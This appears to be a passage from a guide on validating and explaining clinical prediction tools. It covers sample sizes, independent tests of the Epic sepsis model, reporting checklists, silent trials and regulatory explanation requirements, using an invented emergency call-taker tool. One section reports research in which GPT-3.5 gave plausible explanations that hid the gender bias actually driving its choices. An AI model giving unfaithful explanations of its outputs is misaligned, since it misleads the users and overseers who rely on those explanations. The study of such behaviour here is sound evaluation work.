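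*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 outcome events and ideally 200 or more. These numbers come from testing six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset.

Riley and colleagues regard such rules as a starting point, because precision also depends on how the model's estimates are spread. They simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The researchers generated the outcomes from the model's own estimates, so the model was perfectly calibrated by design. But among patients with an estimated risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across studies, so a single study of this size could easily have led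 someone to reject a good model.

To replace the rules of thumb, Riley and colleagues calculate a separate sample size for each measure and take the largest. The developer must supply the expected outcome rate, AUC and calibration, the spread of the estimates, and the acceptable margin of error. For the covid-19 model, with an expected AUC of 0.77 and an outcome rate of 43%, the AUC required 347 patients and the ratio of observed to expected outcomes required 423. The calibration slope required the most, so the minimum was 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate. At that size, the calibration curves from repeated simulations differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range, compared with 20 to 25 points with 100 events. A tighter target for the slope would have required 2,137 patients and reduced the differences only to between 5 and 10 points.

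These totals do not apply to the call centre, where the outcome is much rarer, but they give a sense of scale. Around 8,000 calls would be needed to collect about 400 critical ones. The developers should run the calculation with their own figures and add calls to make up for those with missing data.

Testing subgroups requires far more calls. The developers should compare sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration across groups for whom the tool might work less well, such as older patients or callers who speak through an interpreter. If 5% of calls are interpreted, a sample of 8,000 calls will include about 20 critical interpreted ones. If the tool's measured sensitivity on those 20 is 80%, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 98%, so the result is not evidence that the tool works equally well for interpreted calls. The developers can collect more of these calls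 or state that they do not know whether it does.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

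*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of one such model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. At the threshold examined, the model gave a warning in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with a warning involved sepsis. Of the sepsis cases the model identified, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so its warnings could have given doctors useful information in only 7% of all sepsis cases.

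University of Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction tool, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Most of the dispute was about how to define the outcome. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. But a prediction that a doctor is about to treat sepsis is of little use to a hospital, because the doctor already suspects it.

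*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external validations of the first version of the Epic sepsis model, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

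Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can adjust it to its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained it to predict sepsis under a standard clinical definition. In the largest independent test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems after each had switched to the new version. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

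| Health system | Sepsis rate in the analysis | AUC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Warned patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better. The old one, which ran silently at the same sites, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the differences between sites are large enough to matter. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of its cases, so it would have found fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common.

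The table also makes the model look better than it is, partly because it counts each visit or stay once, however many high scores the patient had. When the researchers counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 high scores to find one that was correct. Silencing repeat warnings for eight hours substantially reduced the number of warnings, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

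The other problem is missing data. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. Those patients got no usable warning before sepsis began, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

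The new version was already in use, so its warnings may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. That would have made some warnings appear correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because the recorded sepsis rate did not change after the switch and staff had already been getting warnings from the old version. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the warnings. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

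Independent testing found faults in the first version, and the second version improved on it. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A centre buying a tool should therefore check that the published evidence covers the version it will get, and test that version on its own cases.

### Checklists for reporting and bias

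TRIPOD+AI, which covers reporting, is one of two checklists that help outsiders judge a validation study. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report so that a reader can tell why they did the study, what they did and what they found. The list applies equally to traditional statistics and machine learning, and replaces a 2015 version. Collins and colleagues prefer "evaluation" to "validation" because a good result in one place does not make a model valid everywhere.

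A study can report everything on that list and still be badly designed. PROBAST+AI is used to judge whether a study's results are likely to be biased, with 16 questions on how researchers built a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. The 18 evaluation questions fall into four groups, shown here with a fault that each could help find in the invented call-taker tool.

| Group | What the questions cover | Fault in the invented example |
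|---|---|---|
| Participants and data (3) | Suitable data and study design; cases that represent the intended population | The test includes only calls to which the centre sent an ambulance |
| Inputs (4) | Same definitions and preparation for everyone; recorded without knowledge of the outcome; available when the tool is used | Staff added "breathless" to some records after learning that the patient had died |
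| Outcome (4) | A suitable definition, applied equally to everyone; judged without using the inputs; a sensible interval after the prediction | Reviewers settled doubtful outcomes by reading the call notes |
| Analysis (7) | New test data, enough cases, missing data, the mix of cases, leakage, resampling and choice of measures | The developers dropped calls with no recorded age, many of them from strangers in the street |

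Reviewers also judge whether the participants, inputs and outcome match the intended use.

These questions would have raised doubts about the first Epic model. It used antibiotics as an input, but Epic also used clinicians' actions, such as ordering antibiotics, to date the onset of sepsis, so the input and the outcome overlapped. Such faults are common. The research behind PROBAST+AI included several reviews of published AI prediction models, and Moons and colleagues report that most of the studies were at high risk of bias, for reasons including small samples, poor handling of missing data and inadequate measures of performance.

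Both checklists come from medicine, but little in the 18 questions is specific to it. An office that screens reports of child neglect could use them almost unchanged. Completing the form does not prove quality, especially if the developers answer the questions about their own study. Someone with no stake in the release should answer them, with access to the data as well as the report.

### The silent trial

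Past records are tidier than live ones, so a tool that does well on past cases may do worse on live data. A silent trial checks for this by running the tool on live cases as they arrive, without showing its output to the people making decisions. *The silent trial* describes a model built to detect blocked kidneys in infants with a swollen kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on past cases to 0.50 on live ones, which is no better than guessing.

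Without the silent trial, doctors could have received useless advice from a model with strong published results. The researchers traced the failure to changes since they had built the model: the live patients had a different spread of ages, the mix of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images came in a new format. After they corrected for these, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

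For the invented call-taker tool, a silent trial could work as follows.

The software reads each call record as the call-taker fills it in, calculates an estimate within 90 seconds and stores it with the time. Call-takers, nurses and their managers cannot see the estimates, because some might act on them, and the trial would then no longer show how the centre performs without the tool.

A patient's 24 hours may be over long before the hospital record reaches the centre, so the developers wait for the records and then match them to the calls. The people who decide whether a patient needed critical care should not know the estimate. Some calls will have no match, for example because the patient went to a hospital in another region. The developers should check whether these calls differ from the rest.

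**Missing inputs.** Nearly every past record includes the patient's age, but in the first 90 seconds of a live call, the caller may not have given it, and the software may produce no estimate. Suppose this happens in 120 of 1,000 calls, including 6 of the 50 critical ones, and the tool identifies 35 of the other 44 critical calls. Its sensitivity is about 80% among calls with an estimate but 70% among all critical calls, and the centre should judge the tool by the 70% figure.

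Developers should count warnings per shift. A centre with 200 calls a day would get about 27 warnings, or nine in each eight-hour shift, and about three of the nine would be right. Some hours can have more warnings than the average, so the developers should also report the number in the busiest hours and compare it with the number of nurses on duty.

The developers can also compare the hidden warnings with what call-takers did on their own. Suppose that call-takers escalated 33 of 50 critical calls and the tool would have warned about 40. If 30 calls were in both groups, 7 were in neither. The tool could then add at most 10 patients. The 3 patients whom only the call-takers found would be at risk if staff came to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance, and comparing the totals of 33 and 40 would not reveal that risk.

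The centre should set its stopping rules before the trial begins. It could pause the trial if a software fault leaves more than 5% of a day's calls without an estimate. It could stop the trial if the tool finds fewer than 70 of the first 100 critical calls, which would happen less than once in 100 trials if the true sensitivity were 80%. Good early results are a poor reason to stop, because developers who keep checking until the numbers look good will sometimes stop on results that are good by chance. The centre would need about 40 days to reach 400 critical calls, and it should allow longer if winter calls differ from summer ones. If the developers change the model, the count starts again with new calls.

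Hiding the tool's outputs during the trial raises an ethical problem, because a high estimate may concern a patient who is still waiting. The main justification for not acting on the estimates is that nobody knows before the trial whether they are reliable, and this justification weakens as good results come in. The centre should decide beforehand who may see interim results and which results would oblige it to act. For instance, if the trial shows that the standard questions miss most strokes, the centre can improve the questions at once, with or without the tool.

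A silent trial cannot show what people will do with the output, so it would not have revealed how little difference the Copenhagen alerts made to dispatchers. It also cannot show whether patients benefit or how the records will change once staff act on warnings. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a way to measure how a model performs in real conditions before a more expensive trial that measures outcomes. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a silent study was the highest level of published evidence found for two eye-imaging tools, SELENA+ and Medios AI.

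### Tools that write free text

A language model that writes advice doesn't produce a single estimate that testers can compare with an outcome, so they need another way to judge it. Experts can write criteria for each test case before they see any output. For example, a version of the call-taker tool might write a short recommendation when a caller's father suddenly cannot lift one arm. The experts might decide that the advice must tell the call-taker to pass the call on at once, should tell them to ask when the weakness began, and must not suggest aspirin, which could make a bleed in the brain worse.

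Testers should score these criteria separately. An answer that asks about the weakness and gives the correct priority meets two of the three criteria, but it could still kill the patient if it recommends aspirin. Testers should also count serious errors separately, so that good points cannot offset them. Separate scores also show where a tool fails. Medguard, the British prescription checker, would have received a perfect score if testers had measured only its detection of known issues.

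At least two experts should score each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and the testers should report how often the experts disagree. If experts cannot agree on what good advice is, a high score means little. Testers who save time by having a second language model do the scoring should first compare its scores with the experts' on a sample, and check separately whether it catches serious errors. If 40 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error, an automatic scorer that passed every answer would miss all 40 and still agree with the experts 96% of the time.

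A tool can answer the same question differently each time, so one run per case is not enough. Suppose two tools both give safe advice in 95% of runs. The first is always safe on 95 cases out of 100 and always unsafe on the other five. Its developers can look for what those five have in common and exclude similar cases from the intended use. The second has a 5% chance of giving unsafe advice on every case. In ten independent runs of any one case, it has about a 40% chance of giving unsafe advice at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and its developers have no group of cases to exclude. A single run per case would not distinguish the two tools. Repeated runs should also test small changes in the input, such as a misspelling or symptoms in a different order.

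Repeated runs are not a substitute for more cases. Running 100 cases ten times gives 1,000 answers but covers only 100 situations, and the margin of error should reflect that.

Locking is also harder when another company hosts the language model, because that company may update or withdraw it. The developers should record the model's exact version, instructions and settings, and repeat the tests whenever any of these changes. After testing the tool on the written cases, they can run it silently on live records and have experts review a random sample of its advice, plus every answer that recommended no action for a patient who later became critically ill.

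Examination scores cannot replace these tests. An examiner has chosen the relevant facts, written them clearly and ensured there is one best answer. In an emergency call, a frightened person may leave out the most important symptom, and the tool has to work with what the call-taker has typed so far. Examinations also rarely test whether the advice is short enough to use in 90 seconds, or whether the tool indicates when it lacks information. The questions, or close copies of them, may have been in the model's training data, which is another form of leakage. A low score on an emergency-medicine examination would be a good reason to drop the tool early, but a high score would justify little more than testing it on the centre's own calls.

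## What an explanation should contain

Once a tool has done well enough in a silent trial, its developers can choose what to show people alongside each output. It is safer to base that choice on what each reader has to decide. Many developers instead start from what the software can easily produce, such as a chart of the model's inputs.

### What each reader has to decide

The user must decide whether to follow the tool's output in each case. In the hypothetical call centre, the call-taker hears things that never reach the record, so an explanation helps most when it lets them notice that the tool has a fact wrong or lacks one they know. They need to see which inputs led to the warning, which are missing, and whether the call is a kind the tool cannot handle. They also need to know how often such warnings are right. About seven in ten are false even when the software works as intended, and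 after a week with many false warnings, a call-taker who does not know this may conclude that the tool is broken.

The affected person has to decide whether to contest a decision. Suppose a 74-year-old woman waits 40 minutes for a nurse and becomes critically ill, and her daughter asks the centre why. The daughter needs to know what the centre recorded about her mother, what part the tool played, what would have changed the result, and who can review it. She cannot tell from general accuracy figures whether this decision was wrong.

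A reviewer, such as an auditor or the centre's own safety officer, judges the tool across many cases. They need to know its intended use, data, validation results and known failures. The reasons for individual outputs matter less to them, except when they check a sample.

One explanation cannot serve all these readers, because detail that helps one hinders another. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in full to a colleague, simplifies it for an undergraduate, and explains it differently again to friends.

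### The official lists and whom they bind

Several official bodies have listed what an explanation should contain. Only the EU's rules have legal force, and some of them do not apply yet.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes four criteria that decision-support software must meet to fall outside that regulation. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA lists the information it recommends showing to meet this criterion, but developers may meet it another way.

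No explanation could exempt the call-taker tool from regulation, because its users are not health professionals and the FDA does not accept that anyone making a time-critical decision can review the basis for a recommendation. The tool's developers can still use the list as a guide to what a careful reader needs.

The EU's AI Act binds both the providers who develop a system and the organisations that use it, called deployers. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions for use with certain minimum contents. Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects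 that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The invented tool would probably be high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives almost the same example, an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify the call. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk under the same heading. The Commission's classification guidelines are still a draft, so these examples could change.

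An amending law postponed many of these duties in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, that article now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems such as emergency-call tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. Article 86 is in another chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

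Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). If the organisation claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

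The GDPR right can also apply to decision support. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court treated a score as an automated decision in an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, where another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Neither case settles whether a tool's warnings would count as automated decisions if an emergency call-taker follows nearly all of them.

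In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in non-technical language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- **Data:** what data the decision used, and how.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
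- **Safety and performance:** how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is.
- **Impact:** how the system and its decisions may affect the person and society.

Organisations have to follow data protection law, but they do not have to follow the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, which says that it is not a statutory code of practice. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because the law changed in 2025.

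Phillips and colleagues proposed four non-binding principles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under these principles, a system that needs to be explainable should give evidence or reasons for its outputs that the intended readers can understand. The reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in the output is high enough.

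### Where the lists agree and differ

| Item | FDA | Article 13 and Article 14 | Article 86 and the CJEU ruling | ICO | Phillips and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Purpose, user and patient population | Purpose | Not listed | Not listed | Only as a limit on operation |
| Inputs | How to obtain them, why they matter, quality needed | Specifications, when appropriate | Which personal data, and how the decision used them | Data used, and its sources | Not listed |
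| Method | Plain-language summary | Not a separate item | Procedure and principles actually applied | How inputs become outputs, in everyday language | Reasons for the output or the process |
| Test results | Results of clinical validation | Expected accuracy, and what could change it | Not listed | Accuracy, reliability, security, robustness | Not listed |
| Differences between groups | Groups with untested or variable results | When appropriate | Not listed | Fairness tests, and treatment of similar people | Not listed |
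| The case at hand | Relevant facts, and missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Help with interpreting the output | Main elements of the decision | Reasons for this result | Evidence or reasons for this output |
| When not to rely on the tool | Limits found in studies | Foreseeable risks, and how to override or stop the system | Not listed | Limits, as part of staff training | Cases outside the design or with low confidence |
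| People responsible | Not listed | Provider's contact details | Role of the tool in the decision | Contact for a human review | Not listed |

The requirements differ mostly because each body had a different reader in mind. The FDA was thinking of a doctor about to act on a recommendation, so it asks for validation results. The CJEU was thinking of a customer refused a contract, who needs to know what the company did with their data. A centre that wrote explanations only for the call-taker would therefore leave out information the patient's family has a right to know.

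The FDA's worked examples are more useful than its list because they show how a detailed explanation can still fail. In one example, a fictional tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers name the intended user and patients, and report that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The explanation fails because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record the tool used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation for this patient.

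One example that passes is a tool for patients with chronic lung disease. It shows the patient's average daily steps next to the average for patients with similar age and severity, and it notes any days with missing data. Only the FDA's list explicitly includes missing, corrupted and unexpected inputs, and this is the item on it that would help the call-taker most. A call-taker needs to know during the call that the tool is working without the patient's age, whereas a doctor can look up a missing test result later.

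Article 13 gives providers a lot of discretion. It requires figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", and information about how the system can explain its output only "where applicable". A provider whose tool offers no explanations could try to argue that the second item does not apply. But the article also requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and an alarm alone might not allow that.

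Phillips and colleagues go further than the others by making the truth of an explanation its own principle, separate from whether the output is right. The Court's words "actually applied" support the same requirement. The FDA asks for the key variables and suggests that some developers may need usability tests, but these tests show only whether users understand the reasons, so users could pass them and still be misled by a false reason.

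### What each form of explanation can answer

Developers can give reasons in several forms. The table shows a typical example of each, with invented details.

| Form | Example | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Speech 60%, age 40%" | Which inputs contributed most to the estimate? | Would the warning disappear if one of them were wrong? |
| Counterfactual | "No warning if the patient could finish a sentence" | What change to the record would change the output? | Would the same change make the patient safer? |
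| Similar cases | "Of the 50 most similar past calls, 11 were critical" | What happened to patients like this one? | Does this patient differ in a way the record does not show? |
| Highlighted image regions | A coloured patch over part of a lung on an X-ray | Where in the image did the model find its evidence? | What did it find there, and why does that matter? |
| Written rationale | "Breathlessness at this age can mean heart failure" | What argument would support the advice? | Did the model reach its advice that way? |
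| Stated confidence | "Risk: 20 in 100" | How likely is the outcome? | Which facts does the figure depend on, and are they right? |

The table assumes that each explanation is true of the model, which the developers still have to check.

Feature attributions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. Suppose the tool estimates a 20% risk for a 74-year-old who cannot finish a sentence. Counterfactuals show that the estimate would be 6% if the record said she could, 9% if she were 50, and about 2.5% with both changes. A feature attribution divides the increase from 2.5% to 20% between the two inputs. On the log-odds scale, the speech problem adds 1.37 and her age adds 0.93, so speech gets 60% of the total and age gets 40%. The division is this simple only because the two effects are additive. In many models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so developers have to choose a rule for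 dividing the total.

Now suppose the caller adds that the patient's skin is grey, which raises the estimate to 33%. Speech still has the largest share of the attribution, at 46%. But if the call-taker corrects a mistaken speech entry, the estimate falls only to 11%, still above the 10% threshold for a warning. The attribution would have suggested that the main reason for the warning had gone, but a counterfactual would have shown that the warning would remain after the correction.

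Counterfactual explanations suit people who want to contest a decision, and the CJEU suggested telling them how far different personal data would have led to a different result. But these explanations describe how the model behaves and may be poor advice on what to do. For example, a model may estimate a higher risk for people who take a certain medicine because only sick people take it. Stopping the medicine would lower a patient's estimated risk but could kill them.

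The ICO also suggests using counterfactuals to check fairness, by asking whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision. This can reveal that a model uses an input unfairly, but a biased model can still pass the check. The American hospital tool that predicted costs did not use race, so the check would have missed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

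Similar past cases are easy to understand because the reader doesn't need to know how the model works. But someone has to define "similar". Fifty patients of the same age and sex may have had different symptoms, and requiring a closer match leaves fewer cases. Even 50 good matches give only a rough estimate of risk. If 11 were critical calls, the estimate is 22%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

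Image highlights leave the reader to work out what they mean. A radiologist who sees a coloured patch over a lung can look for a tumour there, but a non-expert learns only that the software found something. A written rationale gives the non-expert a complete argument but no way to tell whether it is a good one, because a language model can argue just as fluently for wrong advice.

Stated confidence can mean either the probability of the outcome, such as a 20% risk of critical illness, or how sure the developers are of that probability, which depends on how many similar cases they tested. If a patient's risk is 20%, a screen showing "confidence: 80%" could mean that the patient will probably be fine, but a hurried call-taker might read it as an 80% chance of an emergency. Developers should name the outcome and avoid the word "confidence".

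### What clinicians ask for and what developers offer

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their own work, while the AI experts put more weight on the tools' technical characteristics and performance metrics. What clinicians wanted to know varied with their role and setting. They learned about the tools partly by experimenting with them, and they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong outputs.

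The study was small and covered only one country, and the interviews date from 2024. It also records what people said they wanted, which may not be what improves their decisions. Still, the difference between the two groups is plausible because each asked for what its job requires. A developer needs the AUC to compare two models, but a nurse who has just received a warning cannot do anything with an AUC of 0.85.

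Technical measures are also easy to misread. The ICO gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of explaining accuracy. But developers usually raise precision (also called positive predictive value) by making the tool give fewer warnings, which tends to increase false negatives, or missed patients. Since even a regulator can confuse the two kinds of error, a call-taker should be told that "about 3 in 10 warnings are right" rather than having to work out what "precision 0.30" means.

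The clinicians' wish for practical guidance can conflict with American regulation. To stay outside the definition of a medical device, software must not give a specific directive. The FDA says it will not enforce its rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers who want to avoid regulation therefore have a reason to offer a list of options and leave out what users most want to know. A list would serve users without clinical training poorly, since they are less able to choose from it.

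### A model explanation for the call-taker

The explanation below has two layers. The call-taker reads the first during the call, and the second in training or after a shift. The FDA recommends a similar structure, with the information that matters most for the decision first and further detail available. The example continues with the 74-year-old, before the caller has mentioned her skin colour. All figures are invented.

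**First layer: the warning screen**

| On the screen | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Pass this call to a nurse now. | The intended-use statement sets this action for every warning, and a call-taker who reads nothing else should read this. |
| About 20 in 100 calls like this are critical. Average: 5 in 100. | The first figure prepares the call-taker for false alarms. The second shows that the risk is still four times the usual one. |
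| Because: cannot finish a sentence; aged 74. | The call-taker can check both facts and correct them. |
| Not known: skin colour. Do not wait for it. | The nurse can ask about it after the transfer. |
| Do not rely on this if the caller is not with the patient. | The software cannot detect this, but the call-taker can. |

The 49 words on the screen take about 12 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and the first line takes less than two. The developers have to test whether call-takers can read the rest while listening to a frightened person.

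The risk is a round number because the evidence does not support a more exact one, such as 19.7%. If 300 of the calls in the silent trial had estimates close to 20%, and 60 of those were critical, the true risk could be anywhere from about 15% to 25%.

The explanation lists as reasons only inputs that could change the decision. The estimate would be 6% without the speech problem and 9% if the patient were 50. Either change would remove the warning, so both entries are worth checking. For example, the patient may be unable to finish a sentence because she speaks little of the call-taker's language. If no single change would remove the warning, as when her skin is also grey, the screen should list the main reasons and add "Warning stands even if one is wrong."

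The line about skin colour follows the same logic. The estimate would be 14% with normal colour and 33% with grey skin. Both are above the threshold, so there is no point in delaying the transfer to ask.

When a call produces no warning, as most do, the screen should read "No warning. Finish the standard questions and go by the answers." It needs no risk figure, because the call-taker is not supposed to base the decision on one, and "1 in 100" might reassure a call-taker who can hear that the patient is in trouble. It also gives no reasons, because, as Phillips and colleagues note, people can find it harder to understand why a system did not do something than why it did. The screen should add to this message only when a missing fact could trigger a warning. For example, if the estimate is 4% but would be 12% if the patient had grey skin, it should add "Ask about skin colour."

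The screen must distinguish calls that have no estimate from calls that have an estimate but no warning. In the silent trial, 120 of 1,000 calls had no estimate, and 6 of those (5%) were critical. If the tool wrongly warned on 10% of the non-critical calls that had an estimate, about 760 calls had an estimate but no warning, and 9 of those (1.2%) were critical. If the screen were blank in both cases, call-takers would treat calls without an estimate as four times safer than they are. When the caller's age is missing, for example, the screen should show "No estimate: age missing. Ask for it, and go by the standard questions."

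The first layer leaves out several things that developers often display:

- A bar chart of every input takes time to read and invites the call-taker to argue with inputs that made no difference.
- Similar past calls would repeat the risk figure in a less reliable form.
- A paragraph of medical reasoning could persuade a call-taker who has no way to judge it.
- A general reminder to use judgment would appear on every call, and people would soon stop seeing it. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and a specific condition, such as a caller who is not with the patient, gives them something to act on.

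**Second layer: validation results and limits**

| In the second layer | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| This tool is for calls about adults. "Critical" means admission to intensive care, or death in hospital, within 24 hours. The tool does not identify the illness. | Call-takers might otherwise take a warning for a diagnosis. |
| The tool uses the age and answers you type. It does not hear the call. | A patient's gasping has no effect on the estimate unless someone records it. |
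| It learned from three years of calls to this centre. We tested it on 8,000 later calls. | Readers can see that the evidence comes from one place and that the test was separate. |
| Of 50 critical calls in every 1,000, the tool warns about 35, gives no warning for 9 and no estimate for 6. | These are the results on live calls, which are worse than those on past records. |
| About 3 in 10 warnings are right. | This is what call-takers will experience over a week. |
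| We do not know how well it works for calls through an interpreter. | The test included only about 20 critical calls of this kind. |
| It most often misses strokes and early allergic reactions. | Call-takers can take particular care over the questions about these. |
| Version 1.0. Report errors to the clinical safety lead. | Results apply to one version, and someone has to receive the reports. |

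The second layer omits the AUC, calibration slope and net benefit. Reviewers need these, so the developers should put them in a full validation report that follows TRIPOD+AI, with a link for curious call-takers. The second layer also omits the model's formula, which a reviewer may need to inspect but call-takers could not use to judge an individual warning.

The patient's daughter needs neither layer. If her mother's record had wrongly said that she could finish a sentence, the estimate would have been 6% and the call-taker would have seen no warning. The centre could then write to the daughter:

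> Our software gave no warning about your mother's call. It used her age and the answers the call-taker typed, including that she could finish a sentence. If the record had shown that she could not, the software would have advised passing the call to a nurse at once. The call-taker asked the standard questions and decided to leave the call in the queue. You can ask our clinical safety lead for a review or for a correction to the record.

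The letter explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires, and adds the counterfactual that the CJEU suggested. It also gives the daughter a fact she can dispute, since she may remember that her mother could hardly speak. The centre can write such a letter only if it stores the record as it stood when the software made the estimate, and what the call-taker saw. Developers must build in this storage before release, because staff may later correct the entry that caused the mistake.

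## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

A convincing explanation can be false. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mostly cited skills, personality and age. The researchers then swapped the sexes and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been faithful, the model would still have favoured the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead it chose the woman, now 54, in 70% of runs. None of the explanations in either version mentioned gender.

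Those explanations were plausible, meaning that a reader would find them convincing given what they already believe. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model does. Experts who grade whether an explanation makes medical sense are measuring plausibility. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input or the model and seeing what happens.

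### What Shapley values show and hide

The best-known rule for calculating a feature attribution uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Many developers calculate them with a method called SHAP.

A simplified version of the invented call-taker tool has only two inputs, breathing difficulty and confusion. It estimates a 5% risk for a patient with neither symptom, 10% with breathing difficulty alone, 15% with confusion alone and 40% with both. To explain the 40%, the developers start from a record with neither symptom, add the symptoms in both orders, and average each symptom's contribution across the two.

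| Order | Breathing difficulty adds | Confusion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing difficulty first | 10 − 5 = 5 points | 40 − 10 = 30 points |
| Confusion first | 40 − 15 = 25 points | 15 − 5 = 10 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 15 points | 20 points |

The shares add up to 35 points, which is the full increase from 5% to 40%. But breathing difficulty adds 5 points on its own and 25 for a patient who is already confused, never the 15 points given as its share. A call-taker who read "breathing difficulty: 15 points" might expect the estimate to fall to 25% if that entry were wrong, but it would fall to 15%.

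Models that behave very differently can also have identical shares. The table compares the tool with two other invented models.

| Symptoms recorded | Call-taker tool | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Breathing difficulty only | 10% | 20% | 3% |
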